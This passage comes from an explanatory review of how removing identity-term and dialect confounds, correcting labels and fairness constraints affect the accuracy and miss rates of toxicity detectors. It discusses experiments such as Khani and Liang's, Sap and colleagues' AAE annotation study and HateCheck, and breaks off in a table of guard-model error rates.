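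Balanced data do not prevent the effect, because *w* depends on more than how often the confound accompanies harm. A comment whose legitimate features are all weak takes large weights to fit, so using the confound reduces the required weights most for such comments. If the confound agrees with the label mainly in these comments and disagrees with it mainly in comments that are easy to fit, it gets a positive weight even though it agrees and disagrees equally often. Khani and Liang show that for almost any list of confound values and targets, balanced or not, there are legitimate features for which removing the confound helps on one test set and hurts on another, even though both sets have the same confound values and targets. Developers therefore can't infer the effect of removal from counts of names and labels, although this doesn't mean that balancing usually fails.

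### The toxicity experiment

Khani and Liang then tested removal on about 11,000 Wikipedia comments containing at least one of 17 identity terms. They trained two versions of a logistic regression on the words of only 500 labelled comments, one version with the identity terms and one without them, and repeated this 50 times. Removing the terms lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%.

Accuracy changed much more for individual terms than that small drop suggests. It fell by 40 percentage points on toxic comments containing "gay" and rose by 19 on non-toxic comments containing it. In the example of the 10,000 comments, where 400 mentions are abusive and 600 harmless, changes of this size would mean 160 more missed comments and 114 fewer false alarms. At these rates, removal lowers accuracy on a term's comments if more than about 32% of them are toxic, and in the Wikipedia data that Dixon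 and colleagues studied, the share for "gay" was probably above half. A website that considers a false alarm much worse than a miss might still choose removal.

Removal also made the detector treat the terms far more evenly. The largest gap between two terms in the share of toxic comments detected fell from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points, and the largest gap in the share of non-toxic comments cleared fell from 20.5 to 1.8. But at least some of the drop in the first gap came from detecting less of the abuse that mentions gay people, which does not help the people that abuse targets.

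Deleting group names does not always reduce detection. In experiments by Kennedy and colleagues, it made a BERT detector miss more hate on Gab. On Stormfront, the detector missed 43% of hateful sentences with the names deleted and 46% with them present, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Deletion still led to more false alarms on Stormfront, where precision fell from 58% to 53%.

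### Replies from the other side

The detector that saw the identity terms was 90.1% accurate on the original comments. Khani and Liang also counted how often its verdict stayed correct whichever of the terms a comment contained, and this worst-case accuracy was only 74.9%. So for about 15% of comments, the detector was right but would have been wrong if the comment had named some other group. The version without the terms stays at 89.0% because changing them can't affect its verdict. The calculation assumes that a comment's label never changes with the group, which is sometimes false, but such cases would have to be very common to explain most of the gap.

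Detectors that use the names still produce many false alarms. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models. For text about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 samples and wrongly flagged 508, so 15% of its flags were right. Nearly all the detectors had the same problem with this group. The harmless samples that detectors flagged included one calling gay people awesome.

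More training data should also weaken Khani and Liang's argument, since it leaves fewer features unseen. They tested this with images of two handwritten digits side by side. The task was to name the left digit, and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. With 1,000 labelled images, hiding the identity of the right digit lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on matching pairs and rose by 10.7 on the others. The difference between the models with and without that information shrank as they added training images. Developers of commercial detectors usually have far more than 500 labelled comments, and they often start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. For them the effect is probably smaller, except where abuse takes forms that are rare or new. More data would not weaken the argument from necessity, however, because no amount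 of training lets a detector recover a target that the text no longer contains.

Khani and Liang propose robust self-training as a way to keep the accuracy without the confound. The model with the confound first labels many unlabelled comments. A second model, which doesn't have the confound as an input, then trains on both the original labels and the new ones. In the two-feature example, the first model would give an unlabelled comment with *z*₁ = 0 and *z*₂ = 1 a score of *a*, and the second model would learn a weight of *a* for *z*₂. Its predictions are then identical to the first model's, but changing the group's name no longer affects them.

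If the copy agrees with the original model on every real comment, it makes the same false alarms, and a test that swaps names would no longer reveal them. In practice the copy was imperfect, which partly helped. On the digits, self-training restored the overall accuracy of 92.7% and kept some of the improvement on pairs that don't match. On toxicity it reached only 89.6%, recovering about half of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic about certain groups but not about others, and no model can judge these without knowing the group. They also found biased labels, so part of the lost accuracy may have been agreement with annotators' mistakes.

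### Shifting to another confound

Real detectors can use several confounds, and removing one can increase the weight on the others. Khani and Liang's example again has one training example with a target of 2, but now it has one legitimate feature and two confounds, all with the value 1. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 each. If developers remove one confound, the weights on the two remaining features rise to 1, which makes the model 50% more sensitive to the remaining confound.

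They found a small effect of this kind in photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell whether a person wore lipstick and the confounds were earrings and hair colour. Without hair colour, the model's accuracy on people who wore earrings but no lipstick, where the earrings misled it, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

Later research suggests that language models have a related problem. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four methods of reducing bias on ten models, each time targeting one kind of stereotype, such as gender or religion. The methods sometimes reduced the targeted bias but often increased others or made the models less coherent. The tests compared how likely a model rated different sentences, so they don't show that a harm detector's errors would shift in the same way.

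*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how removing a confound can worsen detection even if the weights on the others stay the same. In its simplified model, each feature contributes a fixed amount of evidence for or against the label, and the sign of the total determines the prediction. Suppose the legitimate evidence in an abusive comment counts 2 towards flagging it. A group's name counts 1.5 towards flagging if present and 1.5 against if absent, and swearing counts 3 in the same way. An abusive comment that names the group without swearing scores 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the detector flags it. If developers remove the name as a feature, it no longer helps offset the misleading absence of swearing, so the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the detector misses the comment.

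In the same model, removal improves the worst case. An abusive comment with neither the name nor swearing scores −2.5 before removal and −1 after it. Alavi proves that, in this model, accuracy on the worst-off group never falls as developers remove more confounds, though accuracy on other groups can. They don't have to remove every confound, only enough that the legitimate evidence outweighs the remaining ones combined. In the example, removing the swearing but not the name is enough.

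Alavi checked this on photographs of birds, using the background and a watermark as confounds. Making the background uninformative lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Making the watermark uninformative lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst-off group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background made uninformative, to 85.8% with the watermark made uninformative, and to 98.2% with both. These gains required edits that did not change the bird. When 5% of the background edits also replaced the bird but kept the old label, accuracy on the worst-off group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Developers who swap group names in comments run the same risk if some of the swaps change whether a comment is abusive.

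Another of Alavi's experiments is closer to what a detector faces when it judges veiled abuse. A network had to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four artificial confounds, and it could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone. Removing more confounds lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points even on groups of pictures where no remaining confound pointed to the wrong animal, which should have been unaffected. Most of that loss came when the last confound was removed. Accuracy fell because the confounds had been correcting the network's mistakes about the animals.

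## The case for correcting labels and data instead

Developers usually take the harm labels as given, whether they remove a confound or keep it. The third view is that they should correct the labels first. In the earlier example, annotators wrongly labelled 100 harmless mentions of the group as abusive. If developers delete the group's name, training still penalises the detector for scoring those 100 comments as harmless. The detector then learns to flag whatever else the comments have in common, such as slang that members of the group use with each other. Correcting the 100 labels removes that penalty and weakens the link between the name and the abusive label, without deleting any text.

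The best evidence for this view concerns dialect, because annotators who don't speak AAE can mistake it for hostility.

### What annotators know about the writer

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of labelled tweets, using a statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection, which has about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one, which has about 100,000.

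Classifiers trained on these labels made different errors for different dialects. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. It also passed 8% of the offensive or hateful white-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1% of those in AAE. These figures probably understate the problem, since a harmless AAE tweet that annotators had labelled offensive counts as a correct detection when the classifier flags it.

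Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 1,351 of the tweets again to find out whether the annotators were part of the cause. Each tweet got five judgements from each of three separate groups. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a proxy for the writer's race. The third was told to consider the writer's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

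| | Could offend anyone | Offends you |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect shown | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race considered | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to think that a tweet could offend anyone. Only the instruction about race significantly changed how often workers were offended themselves. Since the tweets were the same for all three groups, part of the correlation between AAE and offensiveness must come from what annotators knew or assumed about the writer.

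The experiment doesn't show which answers were right. Sap and colleagues point out that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may answer differently when race comes up, and 75% of their workers were white. The wording of the question mattered more than the extra information. Workers who saw only the tweet said "yes" 16 percentage points more often when asked whether it could offend anyone than when asked whether it offended them. Developers therefore have to decide what a label means before looking for mistakes.

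Annotators' attitudes also affect the labels. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A detector trained on their labels would learn to flag harmless tweets by Black users and miss abuse against them. Better labels could reduce both errors, but hiding the dialect from the detector would not help it catch the abuse it misses.

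### Debiasing without new labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared relabelling with methods that leave the labels unchanged. They trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on 86,000 tweets from the larger collection, 32,000 of them labelled toxic. They looked at dialect and at three classes of trigger word: neutral identity terms, words for minorities that are offensive in some contexts (including slurs and reclaimed slurs such as "queer"), and swear words that don't refer to any group. Swear words had the strongest correlation with the toxic label, at 0.67, compared with 0.26 for the sometimes offensive words for minorities and 0.04 for neutral identity terms.

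One method, ensemble debiasing, trains RoBERTa alongside a simple model that sees only, for example, the number of swear words. During training, the two models make a joint prediction,

softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*)

where *p* holds RoBERTa's probabilities for "toxic" and "harmless", and *b* holds the simple model's. The positive number *g*(*x*), which the ensemble learns, sets how much to trust the simple model on tweet *x*. Suppose that *g*(*x*) is 1, that RoBERTa is undecided about a tweet with a swear word, and that the simple model gives it a 90% probability of being toxic. The joint prediction is then also 90%. If the tweet is toxic, the loss is only 0.11, so RoBERTa has little reason to learn that swear words indicate toxicity. If it is harmless, the loss is 2.3, so RoBERTa has a strong reason to find out what makes it harmless. After training, developers discard the simple model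 and use RoBERTa alone.

The other methods filter the data and can be used without knowing the confound in advance. AFLite repeatedly trains simple linear classifiers on parts of the data and discards examples that most of the classifiers get right, on the theory that such easy examples contain shortcuts. DataMaps tracks the model's confidence in each example's label during training and sorts the examples into easy, ambiguous and hard. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the data in each case.

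The table shows results on about 12,900 test tweets. The last two columns give false positive rates on tweets containing the words in question.

| | Overall F1 | Neutral identity terms | Swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 92.3 | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Ensemble, against swear words | 85.6 | 14.0% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble, against all trigger words | 86.9 | 11.2% | 44.6% |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 11.3% | 68.0% |
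| DataMaps, hard examples | 92.6 | 6.3% | 62.0% |
| DataMaps, easy examples | 91.9 | 5.9% | 60.3% |

Ensemble debiasing against swear words cut false positives on harmless tweets containing them by a third. At most about 250 of the 3,236 test tweets with swear words can have been harmless, given the F1 of 97.3 on those tweets, so the method corrected roughly 50 false positives at best. But accuracy on the whole test fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, or nearly 600 more errors, although some of these may be disagreements with wrong labels. Putting the simple model back restored accuracy to 94.2%, so debiasing had apparently removed evidence the detector needed. False positives on identity terms also rose, perhaps because the model began to rely on another confound instead.

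Filtering barely lowered F1, but it also barely affected false positives on swear words. The easy examples had a stronger correlation between swear words and toxicity than the full data (0.77 instead of 0.67), yet the model trained on them had slightly fewer false positives on swear words. Weakening a correlation in the data therefore doesn't reliably weaken a detector's reliance on it, so changing the data alone may not be enough.

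Zhou and colleagues also tested their models on 3,000 sentences that people had written to fool detectors, including 300 toxic ones with hardly any swear words, such as a remark that French people smell. Ensemble debiasing helped there and filtering did not, but every model did poorly.

### Relabelling through translation

For dialect, Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels. They assumed that an AAE tweet and its equivalent in white-aligned English should have the same label. They gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data. They then changed annotators' toxic labels to harmless wherever a classifier judged the translation harmless. One tweet, for instance, used a swear word in an idiom for liking something. GPT-3 translated it as "Retweet if you like this!", and the tweet lost its toxic label. The procedure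 changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%.

The next table compares the results. The last two columns show the share of tweets each model flagged in a separate set whose writers had reported their race.

| | False positives on AAE | Overall F1 | Flagged, white writers | Flagged, African American writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 16.8% | 92.3 | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Ensemble, against dialect | 16.1% | 92.3 | 7.5% | 12.6% |
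| DataMaps, hard examples | 13.7% | 92.6 | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 91.6 | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Relabelling did best on dialect, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is much more effective than debiasing. It clearly beat ensemble debiasing, which hardly helped, but training on hard examples came within a point of it on AAE false positives and had a higher F1. The stronger evidence for relabelling is that it reduced the gap between white and African American writers from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points, while training on hard examples reduced it only to 5.3. Nobody had labelled these writers' tweets for toxicity, so we don't know how large the gap should be.

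The new labels are also questionable, because they depend on synthetic translations and a classifier's predictions. The classifier had learned from the original labels, or from the same labels attached to translated tweets, so it could repeat annotators' mistakes. GPT-3 could make an abusive tweet sound harmless, especially since the example translations it imitated left out or replaced the coarse words. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% of the changes on average. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes would be wrong.

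The procedure could only turn toxic labels into harmless ones, and only for AAE. A detector trained on the relabeled data would probably flag fewer AAE tweets even if some of the changes were mistaken. Zhou and colleagues report false positives on AAE but not the miss rate, so some of the improvement may have come with more missed abuse in AAE. They present the method as a proof of concept and strongly advise against using it in practice. They recommend human translations and annotators who speak AAE.

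Machine translation has since improved. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 real AAE tweets into standard American English and back into AAE. Three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 of them, and in 91.3% of cases all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived. *Not Safe for All* (2026), which studies safety filters for image generators, adds a check on toxicity. Its researchers translated prompts into several dialects, had a different model translate them back, and compared the results with the originals using two toxicity scorers and a measure of meaning. A relabelling project could use a similar check to catch translations that soften abuse.

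A model's judgement is harder to fix. Six open models classified the sentiment of each tweet in the collection. To exclude translation errors, the analysis covered only natural-sounding tweets for which a model gave the same answer before and after the tweet was translated into standard English and back. For 13% to 48% of these, depending on the model, the answer still changed when the tweet was in standard English. The test measured sentiment rather than toxicity, but a model whose answers depend this much on dialect is a poor tool for finding wrong labels.

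### Cost, and language models as annotators

Relabelling by people is expensive, but developers can reduce the cost by relabelling only some of the data. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid about 8.3 cents per label for German TikTok comments. At that price, five new judgements on each of the 86,000 tweets would cost about $36,000. Three judgements on each of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets would cost about $2,100, though annotators who know the dialect might charge more. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) also relabelled selectively, using GPT-4o to relabel only those of its 107,800 texts that most influenced a model's mistakes.

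Language models can label data far more cheaply than people can. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to decide whether comments were hostile to immigrants, at about a tenth of a cent per label. They trained classifiers on either 3,800 human labels or about 25,000 from GPT-5.2, and tested them against the majority judgement of human annotators. The classifier trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better with three of the four underlying models, at about a tenth of the cost.

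These savings are worth little if the new labels contain the same confound. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 language models 20 short messages, each in standard American English and in AAE. Eighteen of the models called the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. The sample was small and Törnberg wrote the pairs for the test, but the models came from nine organisations, so switching models is unlikely to solve the problem. Törnberg also warns that the usual precaution, comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small sample, would probably not reveal such a bias.

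Other tests found further problems with using LLMs to label data. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators on 86% of texts. It labelled 748 texts hateful that the annotators had considered harmless, compared with 270 of the reverse, so relabelling with it might increase false alarms. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla and found that small changes in the instructions changed their labels. Larger models were not consistently more reliable.

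Changing the question put to the labeller can improve labels considerably. Hakimi and colleagues first asked GPT-5.2 for a single verdict on each comment. It tended to label comments hostile if they mentioned immigration and sounded negative, even when the writer was criticising a policy. They then asked two questions instead: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays those groups negatively. On comments about welfare and economic competition, the share it labelled hostile fell from 62% to 34%, within a percentage point of the human figure. The same two questions had already helped human annotators, who agreed poorly when asked for a single verdict.

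Even after the improvement, GPT-5.2 labeled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than humans did. Classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident in their errors than classifiers trained on human labels. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for the classifiers trained on human labels. Moderators who review only uncertain cases will therefore miss more of these errors.

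### When annotators disagree

Correcting labels requires some agreement on what the correct label is. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three researchers relabelled existing datasets after agreeing on guidelines. Their agreement on hate speech was only 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 and 0.71 on two other tasks. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), four experienced annotators relabelled 91 comments from German newspaper sites. Each changed between 16 and 26 labels, but only five of the original labels were judged wrong by all four. They also said that between 18 and 45 comments lacked the context needed for a judgement.

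*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators contradict their own earlier labels about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Relabeling a dataset may therefore replace old mistakes with new ones. Changing only the labels that every new annotator rejects is safer, but it would leave most disputed labels unchanged.

Some researchers reply that developers shouldn't force a single answer. Perspectivist methods keep each annotator's labels and train a model to predict how each person would judge a text. Xu and Jurgens describe one version, jury learning, which lets developers choose whose predicted votes count. For tweets in AAE, developers could choose a jury made up mostly of people who speak it. This makes the choice of annotators explicit, which improves on a majority vote among whoever took the job. However, Xu and Jurgens caution that group membership doesn't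 reliably predict how an individual will judge a text, so a jury of AAE speakers could still disagree.

Perspectivist models, which are meant to preserve minority views, also seem to work least well for the people who hold them. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with the others. If a few AAE speakers read tweets differently from a mostly white pool of annotators, their judgements may be the hardest to predict. Collecting more labels from the same few people might not help, because annotators who had labelled more texts were not clearly easier to predict. The study didn't look at dialect, however, and some of the annotators who disagreed may have been careless.

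### Correlations that survive

The last objection is that correct labels don't remove correlations that exist in the world. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, relabelling lowered the correlation between AAE and toxicity only from 0.41 to 0.35. Wrong labels that the procedure missed probably explain some of the remaining correlation. But *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found that part of the correlation in the same collection is related to the content of the tweets. Two topics were especially common among tweets labelled abusive, and one of them was strongly associated with AAE. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a model can learn and amplify such a correlation even from perfect labels, and proposes training with an adversary.

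Proponents of better data can reply that correcting labels is only the first step. In the example, the group's name still predicts abuse after the correction, because 30% of comments that mention the group are abusive, versus 5% of the rest. Developers could then balance the data as Dixon and colleagues did, which would take about 3,000 more harmless mentions instead of 3,700. They could also collect matched pairs, in which the topic doesn't predict the label. If they balance the data without correcting the labels, the 100 harmless comments stay in the training set labeled as abuse.

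## Whether lost accuracy means lost detection

The three views disagree on whether a detector that becomes less accurate without a confound also misses more harm. Most studies report the damage from removing a confound as a drop in accuracy. But accuracy only measures agreement with the labels, and it counts a false alarm the same as a miss. A drop can therefore come from wrong labels or extra false alarms, even if the detector misses no more harm than before.

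### When the loss is only apparent

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 posts in AAE, of which 100 are harmful. Annotators mark those 100 as toxic, but they also mark 150 harmless posts because they misread the dialect. A detector that flags exactly the 100 harmful posts disagrees with the labels on those 150 harmless posts, so its measured accuracy is 85%. The table compares it with two worse detectors.

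| Posts flagged | Accuracy against the labels | Miss rate against the labels | True accuracy | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 harmful ones | 85% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| All 250 labelled toxic | 100% | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| 50 harmful ones and the 150 mislabelled ones | 95% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

If removing the dialect turned the second detector into the first, developers would measure a 15-point drop in accuracy and a miss rate of 60%, even though the detector would still catch every harmful post. The third detector misses half of the harm but scores 10 points higher than the perfect one.

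*How to be fair?* (2024) calls the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy false because researchers measure both against data that they assume to be biased. It cites supporting experiments on datasets that have both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses such a dataset, which covers 856 school students. People guessed how the students would do, and the researchers trained models on the guesses and tested them against the actual results. Toxicity research has no equivalent of the students' actual results. The best available substitute is a second, more careful set of labels, which can also be wrong.

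Wrong labels can also distort comparisons between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted labels on photographs of faces. When corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups seemed to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0%, but measured against clean labels it grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

Biased labels can also hide a real loss of detection. If annotators overlook some of the abuse aimed at a group, a detector that stops catching that abuse will seem to improve. Training on such labels makes the detector more likely to miss it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that flipping some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels affected fairness considerably more than having too few examples of the group, and that the group's true positive rate was especially sensitive. So developers can't dismiss every drop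 in accuracy as an artefact of the labels.

### When the loss is unavoidable

Removing a confound sometimes forces a detector to make errors even if every label is correct. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a detector's predictions are independent of group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their harm rates. In the example of the 10,000 comments, 40% of the comments that mention the group are abusive, compared with 5% of the rest. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 35 percentage points, so at least one of them must be 17.5% or more.

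Independence means that the detector flags the same share *p* of both sets of comments. If it flags fewer comments than are abusive, at least the difference must be misses, and if it flags more, at least the difference must be false alarms. The error rates are therefore at least |40 − *p*| and |5 − *p*|, which add up to at least 35. The table shows the fewest errors possible at three values of *p*.

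| Share flagged in both sets | Abuse missed, comments that mention the group | False alarms, other comments | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 350 of 400 | 0 | 3.5% |
| 8.5% | 315 of 400 | 315 | 6.3% |
| 40% | 0 of 400 | 3,150 | 31.5% |

The most accurate option misses 87.5% of the abuse that mentions the group. Its overall accuracy is still high, at 96.5%, because comments that mention the group are only a tenth of the total. Zhao and Gordon make the general point that overall error can stay small even when the error for a minority is large.

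If the detector is only approximately independent of group, the minimum falls by the difference between the two flag rates. If a detector flags 30% of one set and 10% of the other, its errors could add up to as little as 15 points.

Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census data by predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They trained a network against an adversary that tried to predict sex from its representation. Without the adversary, the network's rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 18.9 points, and its error rates for the two groups added up to 27.5. A moderately weighted adversary cut the difference to 3.2 points and raised the sum only to 29.5. Ten times that weight cut the difference only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the sum to 36.0. The moderate weight added few errors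 partly because the network already made more than the minimum required by the theorem, which constrains accurate detectors most.

The harm rates in the theorem also come from labels. In the AAE example, annotators labelled 25% of the posts toxic when 10% were harmful. If 10% of posts in standard English are also harmful, and annotators label those correctly, the theorem implies errors of at least 15 points against the labels. A perfect detector would make exactly that many apparent errors. The minimum is zero when errors are measured against actual harm, because both groups have the same rate of it.

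### What the theorem does not cover

Predictions can still depend on a group after its name is deleted, because the rest of the comment often reveals who it is about. The theorem applies when developers remove everything that distinguishes the groups, which is the goal of adversarial training.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect detector meets a different goal, equal error rates across groups. It flags 40% of the comments that mention the group and 5% of the others, with no errors in either set. When an imperfect detector has equal error rates, its flags can still be less reliable for one set than for the other. If it misses 20% of the abuse and flags 10% of the harmless comments in both sets, 84% of its flags are right for comments that mention the group and only 30% for the others. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem that such a difference is inevitable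 when harm rates differ.

The theorem also doesn't cover purely linear removal. For representations, the minimum depends on how much the two groups' whole distributions still differ, and linear erasure only makes their averages equal. Suppose abusive comments that mention the group score 1.5 and harmless ones −1, while abusive comments among the rest score 1.9 and harmless ones −0.1. If 40% of the comments that mention the group and 5% of the rest are abusive, both sets average zero, yet a threshold of 1 catches all the abuse in both without a false alarm. Experiments would have to show whether detectors can separate abuse this well using real representations.

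### Equal accuracy on biased labels

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, studied the trade-off between overall accuracy and equal accuracy across groups. They used the smaller of the two tweet collections in which Sap and colleagues had found annotators' bias against AAE. A BERT detector trained only for accuracy scored 88.84% overall, with a gap of 5.88 points between AAE and other tweets. The researchers then added the squared difference between the two groups' losses to the training objective as a penalty, weighting each loss so that toxic and harmless tweets count equally. They also trained a second network to produce detectors for any chosen balance between the two goals, so that a developer can see the options before picking one.

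They compared this penalty with one designed to equalize miss rates and with an adversary designed to equalize false positive rates. All three narrowed the accuracy gap and lowered overall accuracy. The new penalty left a gap 0.9 points smaller than the miss-rate penalty did, at the same overall accuracy. The adversary lowered accuracy the most. Results were similar for comments about men and women from another dataset, where the original detector scored 84.68% with a gap of 3.88 points.

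Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that label bias limits their results, and the limitation is severe for AAE. Annotators had labelled 96% of the AAE tweets toxic, compared with 75% of the other tweets. A detector that flagged every AAE tweet would be about 96% accurate on them, far better than the trained detector. With such labels, a detector can become more accurate on AAE by flagging more of it.

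Earlier experiments on the same tweets suggest that this happened. In *Fairly Accurate*, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) nearly eliminated a 6.14-point gap in accuracy between AAE and other tweets, while overall accuracy fell only from 92.03% to 91.50%. In testing, the false positive rate fell from 13.3% to 8.8% for AAE and rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for other tweets. But only 302 of the 9,027 AAE tweets were labelled harmless, so nearly all the detector's errors on AAE were failures to flag tweets labelled toxic. The published figures imply that the share of tweets flagged rose from about 86% to 89% for AAE and fell from about 72% to 71% for the others. If many of the toxic labels on AAE are wrong, equalising accuracy caused the detector to flag more harmless AAE tweets.

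### Tests that can tell the difference

Re-annotation is the most direct check. Developers comparing a detector before and after removal need new labels only for the items that the two versions classify differently, because the other items can't change which version is more accurate. The new annotators should know the dialect and should not see how either version classified the items.

Another check is to write test items whose labels are hard to dispute. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created 3,728 such items for *HateCheck*, all short English texts, after interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. The texts form 29 functional tests, each covering one kind of expression. Eighteen tests cover hate, such as threats or slurs, and eleven cover harmless texts that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked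 every text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the text and others from the same templates.

The table shows how detectors of the time performed. The two BERT models were trained on the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues studied, and SiftNinja was a commercial service. The last row shows the score a detector would get by flagging every text.

| | Hateful texts flagged | Harmless texts passed | Overall accuracy |
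|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller collection | 75.5% | 36.0% | 63.2% |
| BERT, larger collection | 65.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Perspective, December 2020 | 89.5% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| SiftNinja, January 2021 | 9.0% | 86.6% | 33.2% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | 68.8% |

The two BERT models had nearly the same F1 (70.8 and 70.3) on test data from their own collections, but they had different weaknesses on HateCheck. The first was right on 34.9% of the texts about women and about 70% of those about each of the other groups. The second was right on 52.3% of the texts about women and only 37.1% of those about disabled people. Perspective was almost equally accurate across the groups, but it labelled as harmless only 15.6% of the harmless texts that quote hate to condemn it.

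If a detector catches fewer hateful texts on HateCheck after developers remove a confound, annotators' mistakes probably don't explain the drop. A good result is less informative because, as Röttger and colleagues stress, passing a test shows only that the detector lacks one particular weakness. The texts average nine words, come without context and contain little language specific to any community, so they can't show whether a detector still recognises abuse in AAE. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages but omits the tests for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

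Developers also need miss rates for each targeted group, because averages can hide large changes. Without identity terms, Khani and Liang's detector lost about one point of average accuracy, but 40 points on toxic comments containing "gay". *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found large differences between groups and between kinds of hate. In one dataset, Google's general text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half were harmless. Perspective missed 20.9% of the toxic texts in a set of long, explicit comments. In a set of mostly veiled comments, it missed 75.4% of the toxic texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

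Perspective's AUROC on the veiled texts was still 0.83, so its scores contained much more information about harm than its verdicts did. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate but also raised more false alarms. Removing a confound can shift a detector's scores in the same way, including a probe's, and a fixed threshold then misses more harm even if the harm signal is intact. Comparing miss rates at the same false positive rate distinguishes shifted scores from a lost signal.

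Miss rates by group are not conclusive either. Hartmann and colleagues point out that these rates are only as reliable as the labels, and that a group whose examples include more borderline cases will seem worse protected than it is. To avoid both problems, they also swapped group names in 34 harmless sentences, but this test can't reveal hate that a detector misses.

Some fairness tests can't show whether a model has become worse at detecting harm. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to give nearly equal scores to sentences that differ only in the group they name. The variation between groups almost vanished, but the evaluation used only hateful sentences and did not report accuracy or AUROC. A model that gave every sentence the same score would also pass. In the researchers' illustration, the scores for three versions of a sentence, about Black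 people, white people and immigrants, change from 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 to 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. A website with a threshold of 0.70 would then flag all three versions instead of two, and one with a threshold of 0.75 would flag none.

### Errors of current models and guards

Accuracy is just as poor a guide to which language model catches more harm. In Safety-Flag, Hu tested general language models and dedicated guard models on the same roughly 1,400 items, about half of them harmful. The items come from seven existing benchmarks and include veiled hate, attempts to trick chatbots and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

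| | False positive rate | Miss rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 54% |
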